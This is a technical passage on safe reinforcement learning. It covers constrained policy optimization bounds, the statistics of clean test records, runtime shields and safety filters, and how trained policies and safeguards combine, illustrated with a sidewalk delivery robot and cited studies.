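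The resulting guarantees hold only after many updates. Müller and colleagues prove that if the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly, the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and of every limit after a number of updates proportional to ε⁻¹⁰. Halving the permitted error then takes about a thousand times as many updates. Lu and colleagues reduce the exponent to 3.5 for a comparable method on discounted tasks with no fixed end, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Both results allow the last policy to exceed its limit d by up to ε, so a designer who wants to rule that out has to train with a limit of d − ε.

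When the algorithm must also learn the transition probabilities as it goes, the 2024 bound on strong regret grows as K^0.93. Ignoring constants, the average excess per episode would fall to 0.01 only after more than 10²⁸ episodes, compared with 10,000 for a bound of √K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves √K with a primal-dual method for problems with finitely many states, provided the designer knows how far below the limits the safest policy stays. Zhou and colleagues give a method that returns a single policy, and the probability that this policy meets the average limit approaches one as training lengthens. Their guarantee applies only to finite problems that meet a technical separation condition.

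These are upper bounds, and actual training can do much better. When Müller and colleagues simulated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, they found their theoretical settings too cautious and chose others by experiment. With those settings, their method stabilized, while the ordinary primal-dual method kept violating its limit. The theorems show that the last policy can be made reliable in principle, but they provide little information about how a large network will behave after a practical amount of training.

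### The bound for Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it, and it works with neural networks. It calculates a new penalty weight at each update rather than gradually adjusting the old one. Each update looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and whose predicted cost, estimated from episodes run under the current policy, is within the limit. "Close" means that the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is at most δ.

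The prediction can be wrong because the new policy may lead the agent into states that the old one seldom visited. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. The average discounted cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × m / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. To find m, take each state and ask how much the expected future cost would change if the new policy chose one action there and the old policy then took over. The largest such change, up or down, is m.

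In their own experiments Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with budgets between 0.1 and 10. If m is 1, the second term is

0.1414 × 0.995 × 1 / 0.000025 ≈ 5,629.

For a budget of 10, the theorem therefore guarantees an average cost of at most about 5,639. But if the cost at each step is at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 at these settings, so every policy satisfies the bound.

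Most of the looseness comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 40,000 here. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the second term to about 12.7, which is still more than the maximum possible cost of 10. Smaller steps also help, but to guarantee an overrun of at most 1 with γ = 0.995, the designer would have to cut δ from 0.01 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and training would then make almost no progress. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a related method, with the same dependence on γ.

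The actual violation can be much smaller than a loose bound allows. In simulations by Achiam and colleagues, CPO kept the constrained cost near its limit. The evidence that CPO works is therefore experimental and limited to the tasks they tried.

### From the theorem to a trained network

The CPO theorem assumes an exact solution to each update, which is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters. The working algorithm therefore replaces the cost with a straight-line approximation around the current policy. Achiam and colleagues warn that approximation errors can produce a bad step and a policy that is over the limit. When this happens, the algorithm makes an update solely to reduce cost. Because of these errors, both CPO and the method in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) also shorten any proposed step that fails a check against the constraint, but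 that check uses estimates too.

The theorems about the last policy are hard to apply to networks for a different reason. Most of them treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each state, but a network shares its parameters among all states, so a change that makes the robot slow down near children may also alter what it does near lamp posts. Lu and colleagues extend their result to a simple kind of approximation, in which the preference for each action is a weighted sum of fixed features. The fast rate then requires the unavoidable approximation error to shrink with the fourth power of ε, so halving the permitted error ε requires features that are 16 times as accurate. Engineers generally cannot calculate the corresponding approximation error for a deep network.

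Even with a perfect network, the algorithm would not know the policy's true average cost. It estimates that cost from a batch of episodes and compares the estimate with the limit d. Suppose d is 0.001 collisions per delivery and the current policy causes 0.002. About 41% of 1,000-delivery batches will contain at most one collision, and the penalty for collisions will then stay the same or fall even though the policy is at twice its limit. Batches in practice may be much smaller. For their simulated humanoid, Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 steps per update in runs of up to 1,000 steps, or about 50 full-length episodes. A policy that fails in one episode out of 50 would show no failures in 36% of such batches. The CPO bound does not account for this error, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges for both methods.

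Achiam and colleagues respond by adding a margin of safety. They train a second network to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, add that probability to the cost, and constrain the larger total. This generally brought the true cost closer to its limit or below it. The margin needed depends on errors that the designer can't measure directly, and the prediction network also makes errors.

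Violations during learning are harder to avoid. An agent that doesn't know which actions are unsafe can find out only by trying them, so Müller and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that exploring an unknown constrained problem without violations requires further assumptions. The 2023 method assumes a safe starting policy, which the agent repeats until it has learned enough to try something else. For a racing car, this could mean driving very slowly to stay on the track. Another solution is to train in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody, but the designer then has to trust the simulator. An agent that keeps learning after deployment faces the same problem again, and any oscillation in its policy can then endanger real pedestrians.

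### Harms outside the cost and conditions outside the training

A constraint applies only to what the cost function records. The algorithm multiplies recorded cost by λ, so a harm that the cost function doesn't record adds no penalty, however high λ rises. If the delivery robot's cost function counts only contact with people, a policy can meet the budget while it forces wheelchair users off the kerb. The constraint may even make this more likely, because driving assertively down the middle of the pavement makes people move away before the robot can touch them.

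One of the CPO tasks shows how easily a constraint can omit a harm. A simulated four-legged robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs, with a cost of 1 for each bomb and a limit of 0.2. Falling over took 10 points off its reward and ended the episode, but added nothing to the cost. A robot that fell at the start of every episode would never reach a bomb, so it would satisfy the limit with zero cost. Leaving falls out of the cost was reasonable for an experiment about bombs, but on a real robot, a report that the constraint held would not cover falls.

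Better optimisation does not help here, because the algorithm may have solved exactly the problem it was given. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore treat specifying the right objective as complementary to constrained training.

The average also depends on the conditions the agent operates in. Suppose the robot hits someone in 0.05% of deliveries on dry pavement and in 2% on ice, and that 1% of its training deliveries were on ice. Its average is about 0.0007, within the limit of 0.001. In a cold month when 30% of deliveries are on ice, the same policy has an average of about 0.0064, more than six times the limit.

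The robot in this example had at least met ice in training, but real conditions can also differ in ways the simulator never represented, such as worn brakes or children who have learned that the robot always stops. Small differences add up over a long run. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of departing from what the simulator would have produced, about 5% of 500-step deliveries will contain a departure. In the worst case, every departure ends in a collision, and the collision rate rises by almost 50 times the budget. Most departures will be harmless, but the training result cannot show which ones. Kushwaha and colleagues class methods that allow for an inaccurate model as robust reinforcement learning, which addresses a different problem from the explicit constraints of ordinary constrained training.

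### What a clean test record supports

A developer might reply that a finished policy needs no runtime safeguard if it has passed its tests without any violations.

How much it has shown depends on the number of tests. If each episode independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

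p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 100 clean episodes, the upper bound is 3%, because a policy that fails in 3% of episodes would still have nearly a 5% chance of completing 100 without a failure. The bound is not an estimate of the policy's true failure rate, which may be zero.

To support a claim of at most one violation in 10,000 episodes, the developer needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could collect them in three days. But if the goal is no more than one collision a year, the developer needs about 11 million collision-free deliveries, which would take the same fleet three years.

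The calculation also has conditions that are easy to break:

- The policy must stay fixed, because retraining produces a new policy with no record.
- The episodes must be independent. A thousand deliveries along one street on one quiet morning may be worth only a few.
- The test must come after the choice of policy. If a developer tests 20 policies for 100 episodes each and all of them fail 3% of the time, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will have a clean record. Anyone who picks that one should test it again on new episodes.
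- Any safeguard must be off, or the testers must count its interventions as violations. Otherwise the record describes the policy and the safeguard together.

The bound also applies only to the conditions and harms that the test covered. Thirty thousand collision-free deliveries in summer don't establish the collision rate on ice, and a test that logs only collisions doesn't measure how many people had to step into the road.

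For mild violations, the developer may well be right to leave out the safeguard. If the worst outcome is a dented parcel and the company can accept 3% of parcels being dented, 100 representative deliveries without a violation are reasonable grounds for that decision. For collisions with people, the acceptable rate is so low that confirming it would take years of testing, unless the developer has other evidence, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone.

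## Theory: what a runtime safeguard guarantees, and on what assumptions

A test record with no violations supports only a statistical claim about the policy tested. By contrast, engineers can sometimes prove that a runtime safeguard prevents violations whatever actions the policy proposes. The proof relies on a model of the agent and its surroundings, so the guarantee may not hold where that model is wrong.

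### Why checking the next state is not enough

As before, the delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from people. It is driving at 2 metres per second towards someone who is standing still, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its braking rate, so it needs one metre to stop.

A simple safeguard might check ten times a second whether the robot's next state obeys the rule. When the person is 1.6 metres away, driving on brings the robot to 1.4 metres, which the rule allows. The same check then lets the robot continue to 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 metres. At 0.6 metres, even full braking can't keep the robot outside the half-metre limit, and it hits the person at about 1.3 metres per second.

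The robot was already lost when it came closer than 1.5 metres at that speed. To be safe, its distance from the person must be at least

0.5 + v²/(2b),

which is 0.75 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second and 2.75 metres at 3. The states that meet this condition form a *controlled-invariant* set, meaning that in each of them the robot has some action that keeps it in the set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, work with the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures, or the *safe set* for short.

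No fixed policy is certain to avoid failure forever if the agent starts outside the safe set. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this by contradiction. If some policy were certain to avoid failure forever from outside the safe set, the states it might visit would form a controlled-invariant set. Adding them to the safe set would make a larger controlled-invariant set, but the safe set is already the largest. A sound safeguard therefore has to stop the agent from leaving the safe set, or some smaller controlled-invariant set that is easier to find.

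### Shields computed from a finite model

Mohammed Alshiekh and others described shields for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the drone never enters an occupied cell".

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to compute a shield by treating the environment as an opponent. The algorithm first marks the states that break the rule as dangerous. It then marks every state in which all of the agent's available actions could lead to a dangerous state. For example, if a drone can fly only north or east from a certain cell, and the wind could carry it into a building either way, the algorithm marks that cell. The algorithm repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are the safe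 set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent within it.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a list. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if necessary. Post-shields work with almost any learning algorithm, but they can disrupt learning if the agent credits the resulting reward to the action it proposed instead of the shield's replacement.

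Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario that Alshiekh and others tried. The researchers said the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Model size is also a limit, because current methods can handle billions of states, but a grid with 100 divisions in each of six dimensions has a trillion cells.

### Filters for continuous systems

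*Backup switching* checks each proposed action instead of computing the whole safe set. Before the robot acts, the filter simulates the action followed by the backup controller, which here brakes. If the simulated robot stops without breaking the rule, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. At 1.6 metres from the person, driving on for another tenth of a second would mean stopping at 0.4 metres, so the robot brakes now and stops at 0.6. Each approved action leaves the robot able to brake safely, so the backup controller will still work if the next action is rejected. But the filter accounts only for manoeuvres that its backup controller can perform. If that controller only brakes, the filter will reject an action after which braking would fail, even if the robot could still swerve to safety.

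A *barrier function* filter corrects actions by degrees. It uses a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the robot, h can be the distance to the person minus 0.5 + v²/(2b). The filter allows h to fall only at a rate proportional to h itself:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, it picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 metres per second, the limits are:

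| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m | 4 | 2 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 1 | −1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

If the policy proposes a steady speed at 2.5 metres, the filter applies half braking. The robot slows down smoothly, whereas backup switching would let it continue until it had to brake fully. But the barrier filter also changes some actions that were still safe, and it needs a suitable h, which is much harder to find for a walking robot than for one that drives in a straight line.

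A *predictive filter* plans a short sequence of actions at every step. The first action has to be as close as possible to the proposed one, and the whole sequence has to obey the rule and end in a state known to be safe. The robot carries out only the first action before the filter plans again. If the filter can't find a new plan, it can use the rest of the previous one. Such a filter can find a swerve that a fixed backup controller would miss, but it has to finish its calculation before the next command is due.

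Engineers can also compute the safe set of a continuous system in advance by *reachability analysis*. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. A robot's position, heading and speed account for four of these, and the position and velocity of each pedestrian add four more.

### What probabilistic shields promise

Sometimes no action is certain to be safe. A *probabilistic shield* permits an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within a set number of steps at or below a threshold ε after taking it. Every permitted action therefore leaves the agent a way to stay within the threshold, but the agent might not follow it.

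Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. An agent passes three points. At each of the first two it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and at the third a 10% chance is unavoidable. The limit for the whole run is 20%. Taking one optional risk gives a total of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and taking both gives 27.1%. A shield with ε = 0.2 permits the first risk because the agent could still choose the harmless action at the second point, which would keep the total at 19%. If the agent survives, taking the second risk gives a 19% chance of disaster from that point on, so the shield permits that too. An agent that takes both risks therefore exceeds the limit without attempting an action the shield would block.

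A shield that remembers past risks can prevent this, but sometimes only by interfering with acceptable policies. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a problem in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave all acceptable policies alone. With a limit of zero, an ordinary shield does both. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of a collision, and a coin toss sends the robot into one of two streets, each with a shortcut that always ends in a collision. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one street is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always collides. When the robot reaches the shortcut in one street, its past actions don't show what it would have done in the other. A shield that blocks either shortcut therefore interferes with an acceptable policy, while a shield that blocks neither allows a policy that always collides.

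They propose two compromises. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the policy would do its worst on every path it did not take. This enforces the limit, but in their experiments the shield permitted only the actions that a zero-risk shield would. An *optimistic* shield assumes the policy would do its best on those paths. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can fail to stop an unacceptable one.

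*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) is a shielding method that trains a backup policy alongside the task policy. It enforces a limit on the probability of a violation over the whole run by dividing that limit among the steps. At each step, it allows the proposed action only if the probability of a violation, with the backup policy in control afterwards, is below that step's allowance. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the allowances add up to at most ε and the starting states are safe enough under the backup policy, the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most ε for any task policy. If ε = 0.01 is split equally over 500 steps, the allowance is 0.00002 per step. They describe an equal split as typically too conservative.

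### A theorem in favour of the filter alone

Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough filter can take over the whole job of keeping an agent safe. They call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in the safe set. In each state of that set, a *perfect filter* has two properties:

1. Whatever action the policy proposes, the filter's output is a safe action.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

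Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that the safe set is not empty and that every training episode starts inside it. The rewards must be bounded, and neither they nor the environment's transition probabilities may change over time. Finally, a perfect filter must exist and stay fixed. Three claims follow:

1. The agent stays in the safe set at all times during training, whichever algorithm trains it.
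2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided that its usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. Take a policy whose expected reward under the filter is within some margin of the best possible. Run through the same filter after training, it is safe, and its reward is within the same margin of the best that any always-safe policy can earn.

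The third claim holds because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. The agent can therefore perform every safe action and no others, so choosing the best proposal is equivalent to choosing the best safe action. The claim covers the policy and filter together. Without the filter, the policy may be dangerous, because training did not require it to learn which of its proposals the filter was replacing.

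The experiment used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. Oh and colleagues could not compute the exact safe set because the car's observations have at least 40 dimensions, so they trained a fallback policy in simulation for two million steps, together with a network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these. One relies on the network's estimate. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, for up to 100 steps, and checks that the car can come to a stop.

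The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs per task, with runs of 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The filter that relied on the network had some, but fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or a standard algorithm whose only safety measure was to end the episode after a violation. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with the two unfiltered methods.

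These results support the first claim more directly than the third. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, and nobody knows the best possible safe reward on these tasks. Oh and colleagues also did not count the two million steps used for the filters in the training budget on which they compared the methods. The task suited the simulating filter well. The pillars do not move, so a stationary car is safe, and the car's world was a simulation, which a filter can predict far more accurately than a real pavement.

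If the theorem's conditions hold, constrained training adds nothing to safety. Mathematically, a perfect filter exists whenever the safe set is not empty, because each state in the set has at least one safe action. The filter passes safe actions and replaces all others with a safe one. Building it is difficult because it requires knowing the safe set, recognising the current state and acting in time.

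### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

In the earlier example, the robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a person who is standing still. A perfect filter brakes when the robot is 1.5 metres from the person, and the robot stops exactly half a metre away.

If wet leaves on the pavement make the brakes work half as well as the model predicts, the robot needs two metres to stop but has only 1.5, and it hits the person at 1 metre per second. The filter has done what the proof requires, but the proof assumed stronger brakes. Designers can base the model on the worst braking they expect, which raises the minimum distance to 2.5 metres in all weather. The guarantee then covers any error up to the assumed bound, but no larger error. Brakes also wear, so a model that was right at delivery may be wrong a year later, which violates the theorem's assumption of an unchanging environment.

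A runtime safeguard does not protect against hazards missing from its list of failures. Suppose the list contains only contact with people, and the safeguard treats a standstill as safe. If someone walks in front of the robot while it is crossing a tram line, the safeguard will stop it on the rails, where a tram could hit it. The safeguard creates this danger, because the policy might have driven on without it.

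The theorem also assumes that the filter receives the true state, whereas a real filter has only sensor readings. If the robot's sensor overestimates distances by 0.3 metres, the robot brakes too late and stops 0.2 metres from the person. A wider margin can compensate for an error of known size, but not for a failure to detect the person, because there is then no measured distance to which the margin can be applied. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields for partly observed environments, which allow only actions known to be safe despite the missing information. Computing policies for such environments is hard and sometimes provably impossible, so these shields use approximations that block more actions than necessary.

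Delay has a similar effect. If 0.3 seconds pass between the camera image and the first braking force, the robot covers another 0.6 metres at full speed. It then needs 1 metre to stop but has only 0.9, so it touches the person at about 0.6 metres per second. Designers can include the delay in the model, but the minimum distance then becomes 2.1 metres.

An episode can also begin outside the safe set. An operator might steer the robot by hand and switch to automatic control when it is 1.2 metres from someone and moving towards them at 2 metres per second. No action can keep the half-metre rule from this state, and the definition of a perfect filter does not cover it, so the designer has to specify separately what the robot should do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed action such as braking or landing, or whichever action is least risky. Full braking would stop this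 robot 0.2 metres from the person, which breaks the rule but avoids a collision.

The safe set can also be empty, as on a crowded pavement if people are modelled as able to move in any direction at any time. No filter can then meet the definition. Designers can accept a small risk or weaken the rule, for example by forbidding contact only while the robot is moving. A proof for the weaker rule can be sound, but it does not guarantee that the robot meets the original rule.

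Planning for a worse case addresses several of these problems, but each added margin shrinks the set of states the filter permits and stops the robot more often. A filter can plausibly ensure safety by itself for a machine with known dynamics, a few state variables and a safe way to stop, such as a robot arm in a fenced cell. For a robot on a busy pavement, the filter's guarantee depends on many conditions that nobody can check in advance, and the policy may still affect safety when one of them fails.

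### How the guarantee weakens as knowledge falls

Oh and colleagues assume in their theorem that the filter already exists. RECREG has three modes, which suit designers with different amounts of knowledge about the environment.

When the model is known, Goodall and Belardinelli can compute the risk of each action exactly, and their limit on violations holds from the first step of training. They tested this mode on four small tasks. On three, the share of safe episodes was above target. On the fourth, 95.1% of episodes were safe against a target of 96%, a shortfall within the margin of error.

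If the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, the guarantee begins only after enough experience and holds only with high probability. The number of visits required to each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which any danger must show itself, ε′ is the permitted model error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 100 states, 5 actions, H = 20, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the expression comes to about 4 billion visits per pair, before an unstated constant. The practical requirement may be far lower, but during those visits the agent has no guarantee. The value of H is an assumption too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that can no longer stop in time, which must crash within a bounded time. A submarine may take much longer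 to run out of oxygen, and a shield that looks only a few steps ahead would miss the danger.

When run without a model, RECREG estimates the risk of each action directly from experience. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these estimates converge and that the final shielded policy meets the limit. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, so it offers little protection to anyone near the robot while it learns.

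Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee from finite data in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For each transition, they calculate an interval that probably contains its true probability, then build the shield for the worst values in all the intervals. The guarantee involves two separate probabilities. All the intervals contain the true values with, say, 95% confidence, and if they do, the chance of a violation is at most the chosen limit.

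The intervals can be wide. In a model with 100 states and 5 actions, 50,000 intervals must all be correct at once. If an action has not led to a collision in 1,000 samples, the shield must still allow for a collision probability of about 1.4%. That figure falls to about 0.07% after 20,000 samples without a collision, but it never reaches zero. To rule out unseen transitions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or, like Castellano and colleagues, that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

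They compared this approach with shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact. On simulated tasks, including versions of Pacman, these shields often missed the required level of safety when there were few or a moderate number of samples, although the agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement, with lower rewards at first. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 45 episodes, 15 in each of three runs. By the rule of three, even if all 45 had no violations, the true violation rate could plausibly be more than 6%, so confidence in a stricter limit has to come from the proof.

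A shield can also limit the average cost across episodes instead of the cost of each one. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this without a model and in continuous environments. As in Sauté, the agent carries a budget for future cost, and a network called a *cost critic* estimates the lowest average cost that can follow each action. When the agent's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget on average, the shield raises the probability of the action with the lowest estimate. The bound on average cost holds throughout training, but it loosens as the critic's error grows, and engineers cannot measure that error directly in a new environment. This kind of shield therefore has the same weakness as constrained training, because it limits an average and relies on a learned estimate to do so.

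## Theory: the risk left when both layers are in place

In an earlier example, the robot's trained policy would hit someone once in 10,000 deliveries, its safeguard missed one collision in twenty, and multiplying the two gave one collision in 200,000 deliveries. That calculation is valid only if the safeguard misses one in twenty of the collisions this policy would cause. A miss rate measured on an earlier version of the policy may be wrong for this one, because constrained training changes which dangerous situations arise.

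### A formula for residual risk

Let a be the share of episodes in which the policy attempts a violation, and m the miss rate on those attempts. Let f be the share of episodes in which the safeguard intervenes needlessly. If a violation does harm H on average and a needless intervention does harm h, then

residual risk per episode = a × m × H + f × h.

The second term is easy to forget because a false alarm usually delays a delivery robot by only a few seconds, but a false alarm can do much more harm. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data from a failed data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument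 displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen an unreliable sign of bus failure and a response that was dangerous when the alarm was false.

### The violations that survive training

Suppose the robot's policy attempts a violation in 5% of episodes before constrained training. Most of these are obvious, such as driving at someone who is standing in the open, and the safeguard misses 5% of them. The rest are subtle, such as passing a parked van too fast when a child is about to step out from behind it, and the safeguard misses 55% of those. Training then removes nearly all the obvious violations but only a few of the subtle ones. With invented but plausible figures, 10,000 episodes look like this:

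| | Attempted violations | Missed by the safeguard | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: obvious | 450 | 22.5 | 5% |
| Before training: subtle | 50 | 27.5 | 55% |
| Before training: all | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| After training: obvious | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| After training: subtle | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| After training: all | 50 | 22.5 | 45% |

Training has reduced attempted violations from 5% of episodes to 0.5%. An engineer who multiplies 0.5% by the old miss rate of 10% will predict violations in 0.05% of episodes, but the true figure is 0.225%, four and a half times as high. The safeguard still catches each kind of violation as reliably as before, but its overall miss rate has risen because most of the remaining violations are of the kind it handles badly.

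Both layers are still worth having in this example. Either one alone would leave violations in 0.5% of episodes, and using both cuts that rate by more than half. But with a different result, training could make the whole system worse. If it left 0.1% obvious violations and raised subtle ones to 1%, the policy would attempt far fewer violations than before training, yet the rate with the safeguard in place would rise from 0.5% to 0.555% of episodes.

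Training does not necessarily increase the share of violations that are subtle. If it reduced obvious and subtle violations by the same proportion, the miss rate would stay at 10%, and if it reduced subtle ones by more, the miss rate would fall. A shift towards subtle violations is plausible when obvious ones are common and easy for the training software to detect, because the algorithm then has many examples to learn from.

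### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed such a shift in a simulated city. They trained a neural network to drive a car by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages. The safeguard was a conventional program that used laser measurements to track objects ahead and applied the emergency brake if a crash was imminent. They ran each version of the driver on 2,400 test scenarios without the safeguard, then replayed the same runs with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each recorded crash. In the lightest traffic, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

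| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the safeguard | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes that the safeguard prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the safeguard | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The fifth version drove much better than the second on its own, but the car was slightly less safe once the safeguard was included. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the safeguard, but 18% more often when both had it. Combining the fifth version's crash rate with the safeguard's old success rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across four levels of traffic. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

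Terrosi and colleagues claim only to show that this can happen. Their driver was still very bad when they stopped training it, they used ordinary reinforcement learning with no cost budget, and they studied only one sequence of versions. Between the first two versions, the crash rate in light traffic nearly halved while the safeguard's success rate stayed at 76%. Their simulation also left out crashes caused by needless braking. But one example is enough to undermine a safety argument that assumes a fixed miss rate, and this one arose even though the safeguard and the driver used different sensors.

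Measuring a new miss rate can take so many deliveries that engineers may be tempted to keep the old one. By the rule of three, direct evidence for at most one collision in 200,000 deliveries requires about 600,000 deliveries without a collision. Measuring the two factors separately may not reduce this number. The rate of attempts takes about 30,000 deliveries to measure, and showing a miss rate of at most 5% takes about 60 attempted collisions, all of them stopped. Those attempts have to come from the trained policy, so if it attempts one collision in 10,000 deliveries, collecting them also takes about 600,000 deliveries. Engineers can search for the policy's failures in a simulator instead, provided they then weight each kind of failure by how often it would occur in use.

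### Fewer violations but just as many false alarms

Suppose the safeguard also raises a false alarm in 1% of safe episodes. Before training, 9,500 of 10,000 episodes are safe, so the safeguard raises 95 false alarms. It also detects 450 of the 500 attempted violations, so about 83% of its alarms are real. After training, 9,950 episodes are safe and the safeguard raises 99.5 false alarms, but it detects only 27.5 attempted violations, so only about 22% of its alarms are real.

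Most of this drop comes from the lower base rate of violations. Even if the miss rate had stayed at 10%, only about 31% of alarms would have been real. As the policy improves, a larger share of the safeguard's interventions are needless, unless the safeguard's designers also reduce its false-alarm rate. If people have to respond to the alarms, they may start to ignore them or switch the safeguard off, which raises the miss rate to 100%.

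The formula for residual risk shows when the safeguard stops being worthwhile. Before training, the safeguard prevents 450 violations but causes 95 needless interventions, so it reduces total harm as long as a needless intervention does less than 4.7 times the harm of a violation. After training, it prevents 27.5 violations but causes 99.5 needless interventions, and the break-even point falls to 0.28. If a needless intervention does half as much harm as a violation, the safeguard therefore reduces total harm with the untrained policy but increases it with the trained one. This hardly matters for a robot that merely pauses, because a needless pause does so little harm, but it matters a great deal for an aircraft that loses its instruments in a stall.

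### Why separate layers fail on the same cases

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failures long before the current interest in learned policies. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority result. If the programs failed independently, they would rarely fail on the same input.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six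 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which engineers had tested and corrected in an earlier experiment, and the shared faults they had analysed occurred at both universities.

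A second program still helped considerably. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Requiring both to fail therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 54, whereas independent failures would have cut it by a factor of about 1,900. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one application and does not mean the method never works. But it is hard to show by testing that failures are independent in other applications. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

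The question is topical again because language models have made programs much easier to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model may well share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically how programs by separate authors can fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If μ is the average of θ over all inputs and σ² is its variance, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is

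μ² + σ².

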